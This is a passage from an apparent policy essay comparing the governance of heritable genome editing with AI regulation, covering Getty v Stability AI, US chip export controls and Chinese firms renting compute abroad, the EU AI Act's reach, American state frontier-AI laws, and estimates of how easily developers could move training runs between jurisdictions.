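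American policymakers debated how to regulate biotechnology in the 1980s and decided to fit it into existing law. "We don't regulate genome editing," Charo says, "we regulate the things that use genome editing." University committees review laboratory work, environmental and agricultural agencies oversee releases into the environment, and the FDA oversees medical treatments. New drugs need approval before sale, while most familiar foods don't, and the FDA steps in only if a problem arises. Charo acknowledges that agencies took a while to settle which of them should oversee edited mosquitoes, and that neighbouring countries need compatible rules because mosquitoes can fly across borders.

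Charo does not discuss heritable editing in the interview, and the laws on it fit her account only partly. A law that permits embryo research but forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo regulates a use. But Charo's approach centers on weighing the risks and benefits of each particular proposal, and the American budget provision stops the FDA from doing that. A companion case study, Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes heritable changes as a contentious use that made the need for governance especially clear.

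Daniel Kluttz, who leads Microsoft's programme on sensitive uses of AI, called Charo's comments "music to my ears". He argues that because general-purpose AI has so many uses, oversight should depend on who is using it and for what. Microsoft's own teams must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant injury or harm human rights. Basing oversight on use is sensible for many products. A company can build a hiring tool and a writing assistant on the same model, and the hiring tool needs closer scrutiny. This approach also suits Microsoft, since rules about uses can place much of the burden on customers.

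The approach works less well when the danger comes from the model's general abilities. A clinic has to transfer an edited embryo before anyone can be born from it, so regulators have a clear point at which to intervene. An AI company can start using a model internally as soon as training ends. Scher and colleagues want governments to intervene before then, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

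In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said governments could set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines, without having to define superintelligence. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small. His opponent, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, thought a legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems. He added that researchers must build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe. Tegmark's standards would avoid the problem of definition, but they would come too late if they applied only when a company wanted to sell a system that was already dangerous in the laboratory.

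### Whether law caused the restraint

The surveys of national law would be an obvious starting point for asking whether law held heritable editing back. Among these texts, only O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, who write about gene editing, use them.

| Text | Treatment of heritable editing | Cites the surveys? |
|---|---|---|
| O’Brien-Udry and Pratt | Main example, within gene editing generally | Yes |
| Baltimore and Lovell-Badge | Main subject | No |
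| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Named in a footnote | No |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Named in a list | No |
| Microsoft Research, Charo interview | Not discussed | No |
| Maas | Not mentioned | No |
| Cihon and colleagues | Not mentioned | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Not mentioned in the main text | No |

Writers on AI governance draw lessons from nuclear history far more often than from genome editing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the nuclear analogy and argues that an analogy can help even when two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, or make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. By that standard, the footnote in the 2023 letter is reasonable, because it only has to show that societies sometimes stop pursuing a technology. Predicting that they would stop pursuing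 AI requires some idea of why they stopped in earlier cases.

Nobody has reported a birth from an edited embryo in any of the countries that have no policy on heritable editing. This is only weak evidence that law is not the main obstacle, since older medical laws may apply in those countries and some of them may lack suitable clinics.

There are other explanations. Greely's remark suggests that scientists did not lack the skill, but the procedure is still unsafe and few couples need it, so a responsible doctor would refuse to try it even if it were legal. A scientist who went ahead could also expect to be condemned as He Jiankui was. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Legal and Regulatory Context for Human Gene Editing* similarly argues that regulation affects how fast biotechnology products reach the market, but that consumer demand, stigma and cultural attitudes also influence which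 products companies develop.

Law has still made some difference. Denis Rebrikov did not go ahead without official approval, and start-ups would have little reason to consider Honduras if they could run trials at home. Law can also discourage people indirectly. Maas says English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Investors may likewise avoid heritable editing in countries where the law is merely unclear.

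These causes are hard to separate because they have all pushed in the same direction. The prohibitions have never been tested by demand for a safe procedure that many people wanted. A prohibition on advanced AI would face strong demand from the start, because companies and the public already find the technology useful.

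## What AI developers do when rules differ

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can divide its work between countries more easily than a fertility clinic can. It might have its headquarters in California, rent chips in Malaysia and sell to customers in France. The evidence on moves abroad therefore depends on whether the training run, the hardware, the product or the company itself crosses the border.

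### Training and British copyright

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying its photographs to train the model. The claim depended on copying within the United Kingdom, but by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd*. Stability had used an Amazon computing cluster outside the country, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains.

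Getty dropped its training claim at the end of the trial, and the High Court gave its main judgment in November 2025. In a further ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge dismissed the claim and had the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided the point.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train their models abroad, beyond the reach of British copyright law. That seems right about the training itself, but the Stability case is not clear evidence of regulatory arbitrage. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Stability chose a foreign cluster to avoid British law, and it may simply have used the machines Amazon had available.

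Getty also argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of its photographs by offering the trained model for download in Britain. The judge agreed that the downloads counted as importation, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, but held that the model was not an infringing copy. She allowed Getty to appeal on that point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing in November 2026.

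If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad could be liable once it offers the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download in Britain. But if it kept the weights on a foreign server and sold remote access, it might still argue that it had imported nothing.

### Chips that Chinese companies cannot import

American export controls are the clearest case of a law causing AI developers to move work. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so some Chinese companies rent the chips in other countries. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes data-centre staff who say a common compromise is to train models abroad, where companies can use better chips, and run the finished models in China, which takes less computing power.

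It was mostly legal at the time for a Chinese customer to send work to a data centre in Malaysia, because American rules covered the physical movement of chips. A company still broke the rules if, for example, it hid its ownership behind a shell company or smuggled the chips into China. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training models on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls.

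The practice fits the definition of arbitrage well, because the companies moved part of their work to places with weaker restrictions. But they were avoiding controls meant to keep China from getting American technology, so the case is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to safety rules. The companies also stayed in China.

It is unclear how much of Southeast Asia's data-centre boom comes from this. The same article reports that contracted capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. American cloud companies also build in the region, so not all of that growth comes from Chinese demand.

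In November 2026 the American government changed its rules. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the two main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.
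- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with headquarters in the United States.

The first threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them.

Moving the training run no longer helps, because the first part of the rule depends on who the customer is. Using a foreign subsidiary doesn't help either, because the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also discourages regulatory competition. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the American government threatens countries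 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Four days before the rule came out, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to rent capacity abroad in case Washington tightened its restrictions. Overseas capacity seems to matter a good deal to them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

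### Products withheld from the European Union

A company can also respond to strict rules without relocating, by not selling in the strict jurisdiction. When Apple launched live translation through its AirPods earphones in September 2025, it left out users in the European Union. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to make some features work with other companies' devices. Apple said it needed more engineering time to keep users' conversations private from those companies. In November, it announced that the feature would reach the EU in December.

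Meta went further with Llama 4, a family of models whose weights it released in April 2025. The terms of use did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that other companies built on the models. Meta had given its reason in 2024, when it held back an earlier multimodal model, citing the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Its main concern then was reportedly privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training.

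Neither case is arbitrage, because neither company moved any work. Neither company mainly blamed the EU's AI Act, either. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how much a law dictated their decisions, since angry customers may put pressure on the legislature. Apple's delay lasted only about three months, which suggests that compliance was possible but inconvenient.

### How the EU AI Act covers a foreign developer

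The AI Act has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to some conduct abroad. For an American company that trains a general-purpose model in the United States and sells access to it in France, the law works as follows:

1. The company is a "provider", because it developed the model and offers it under its own name.
2. By supplying the model commercially in France, the company places it on the EU market. This is true even if the service is free.
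3. Article 2 then applies the Act to the company, whether or not it has an office in the EU.
4. The company must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Before selling the model, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, although some open-source models are exempt from that requirement.
5. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
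6. If the company breaks these rules, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order it to withdraw the model. Under the Act's original timetable, the power to fine providers began in August 2026.

The copyright policy is directly relevant to the problem in the Getty case. EU law lets copyright owners opt out of having their work mined for data, and a provider's policy must respect those opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, states that this duty applies wherever the model was trained. Otherwise, a company could gain an advantage in Europe by training in a country with weaker copyright rules.

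This may be less effective than it sounds. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding, and copyright normally covers only acts within a country's territory. The Act requires companies to have a copyright policy, but it does not make copying in Virginia an infringement in France. If a company ignored an author's opt-out, the author might have to rely on the Commission to act.

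European courts may also hold companies responsible for what their models produce. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Training a model abroad would offer little protection against a claim about an answer a user received in Europe.

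Because the AI Act is based on sales, however, it generally does not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory abroad, no matter how capable the model is. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic published charts that included three internal models it had not released, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. All three concentrate on the largest companies.

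| Law | What triggers the main duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training a model above the same size; annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open |
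| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

A developer would gain little by leaving California to avoid SB 53, the state's AI law. The law defines a frontier developer by the size of the models a company has trained and does not mention where the training took place. The New York act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer that moved to Texas could therefore still be subject to the New York act because it has customers in New York. It would have to give up those customers to escape the act, and few companies would do that to avoid publishing a safety framework.

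California's law also partly fills the gap in the European one. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

### A clinic and a training run

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's three conditions for arbitrage were a large reward, differing rules and freedom to move. AI meets the first, since a leading model can earn billions of dollars. It meets the second less fully than a list of national laws would suggest. A company that wants to sell in Europe and New York has to meet their rules wherever it trains, so the differences that matter to it are mostly in the rules on training and internal use.

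The third condition is harder to judge, and a comparison with an embryo-editing clinic helps. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. The run would then need about 70 million chip-hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million

At $2 an hour each, renting the chips would cost about $140 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 of them.

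| | Embryo-editing clinic | Training run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap editing materials, plus fertility treatment | About $140 million for chips alone |
| Equipment | An ordinary fertility laboratory | About 32,000 H100s and roughly 45 megawatts of power |
| Staff | A small team, which must be on site | A large specialist team, which can work from another country |
| Visibility | Easy to hide until someone talks | Hard to hide the data centre, easier to hide who is renting it |
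| Result | One pregnancy, which nobody can copy | Weights that anyone who has them can copy and use remotely |

A clinic is much easier to set up abroad than a training run, because few countries have the chips and power that training requires. But every patient has to travel to the clinic, while a developer can rent chips abroad without sending its staff, and one successful run can produce a model that serves customers worldwide. Like the Chinese companies, AI developers can therefore move a training run abroad and keep their staff at home.

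Gene editing and AI also differ in what a government can do after someone has taken advantage of looser rules abroad. If a couple returns home with an edited baby, a humane government cannot refuse the child entry. It can only try to punish the parents or the doctors, and the doctors may be outside its jurisdiction. A government can order a company to stop selling an AI model, which works well if the model is on the company's own servers but badly if the public has already downloaded the weights.

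### Whether moving is getting easier

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training needed less computing power than outsiders had assumed (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer.

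backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. A third, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require.

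Better algorithms make the problem worse over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, twice the threefold estimate behind the proposed superintelligence treaty. For a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the chips needed for a 90-day run and the cost of renting them would fall as follows:

| Years from now | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
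|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 chips, $140 million | 32,000 chips, $140 million |
| 1 | 11,000 chips, $46 million | 5,400 chips, $23 million |
| 2 | 3,600 chips, $15 million | 890 chips, $4 million |

At the faster rate, the run would need fewer chips than the new American threshold of about 760 by early in the third year. So a model of any fixed ability is getting much easier to train in a country with few chips.

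It is less clear that leading developers are becoming freer to move. They want better models than their rivals, who also benefit from better algorithms. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures cover only the training of individual models, and a developer needs more computing power for the experiments that lead up to them. Cheaper training helps a follower who already knows which methods work more than it helps a leader.

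A compute threshold can also put a developer's work outside a law's scope without the developer relocating. Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model." If Anthropic has trained even one larger model, it is still a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish the report that California requires with each new frontier model when it releases a smaller one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover more of these smaller models.

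### Threats to leave and actual departures

AI companies have talked about leaving strict jurisdictions more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still in draft. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

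A company can benefit from threatening to leave a jurisdiction even if it never intends to, because legislators may weaken a bill to keep the jobs. Such threats are therefore better evidence of lobbying than of how easily a company could move.

The start-up Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and laid off much of its Chinese staff. The company cited operational efficiency, while outside observers pointed to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on access to chips. Manus had less to move than a frontier developer because it built its product on other companies' models. But the new American chip rule gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to move as Manus did, since a foreign data centre or subsidiary is no longer enough to get access to chips.

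There appears to be no good study of how often AI companies or researchers relocate because of regulation. Surveys of AI talent track where researchers trained and where they work now, but a researcher who leaves Paris for San Francisco may want a higher salary or more chips rather than looser rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt faced the same difficulty with gene editing, but at least they had an index of national rules to work with.

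The state laws may eventually allow a better test. Their heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. But very few companies train frontier models, and New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.
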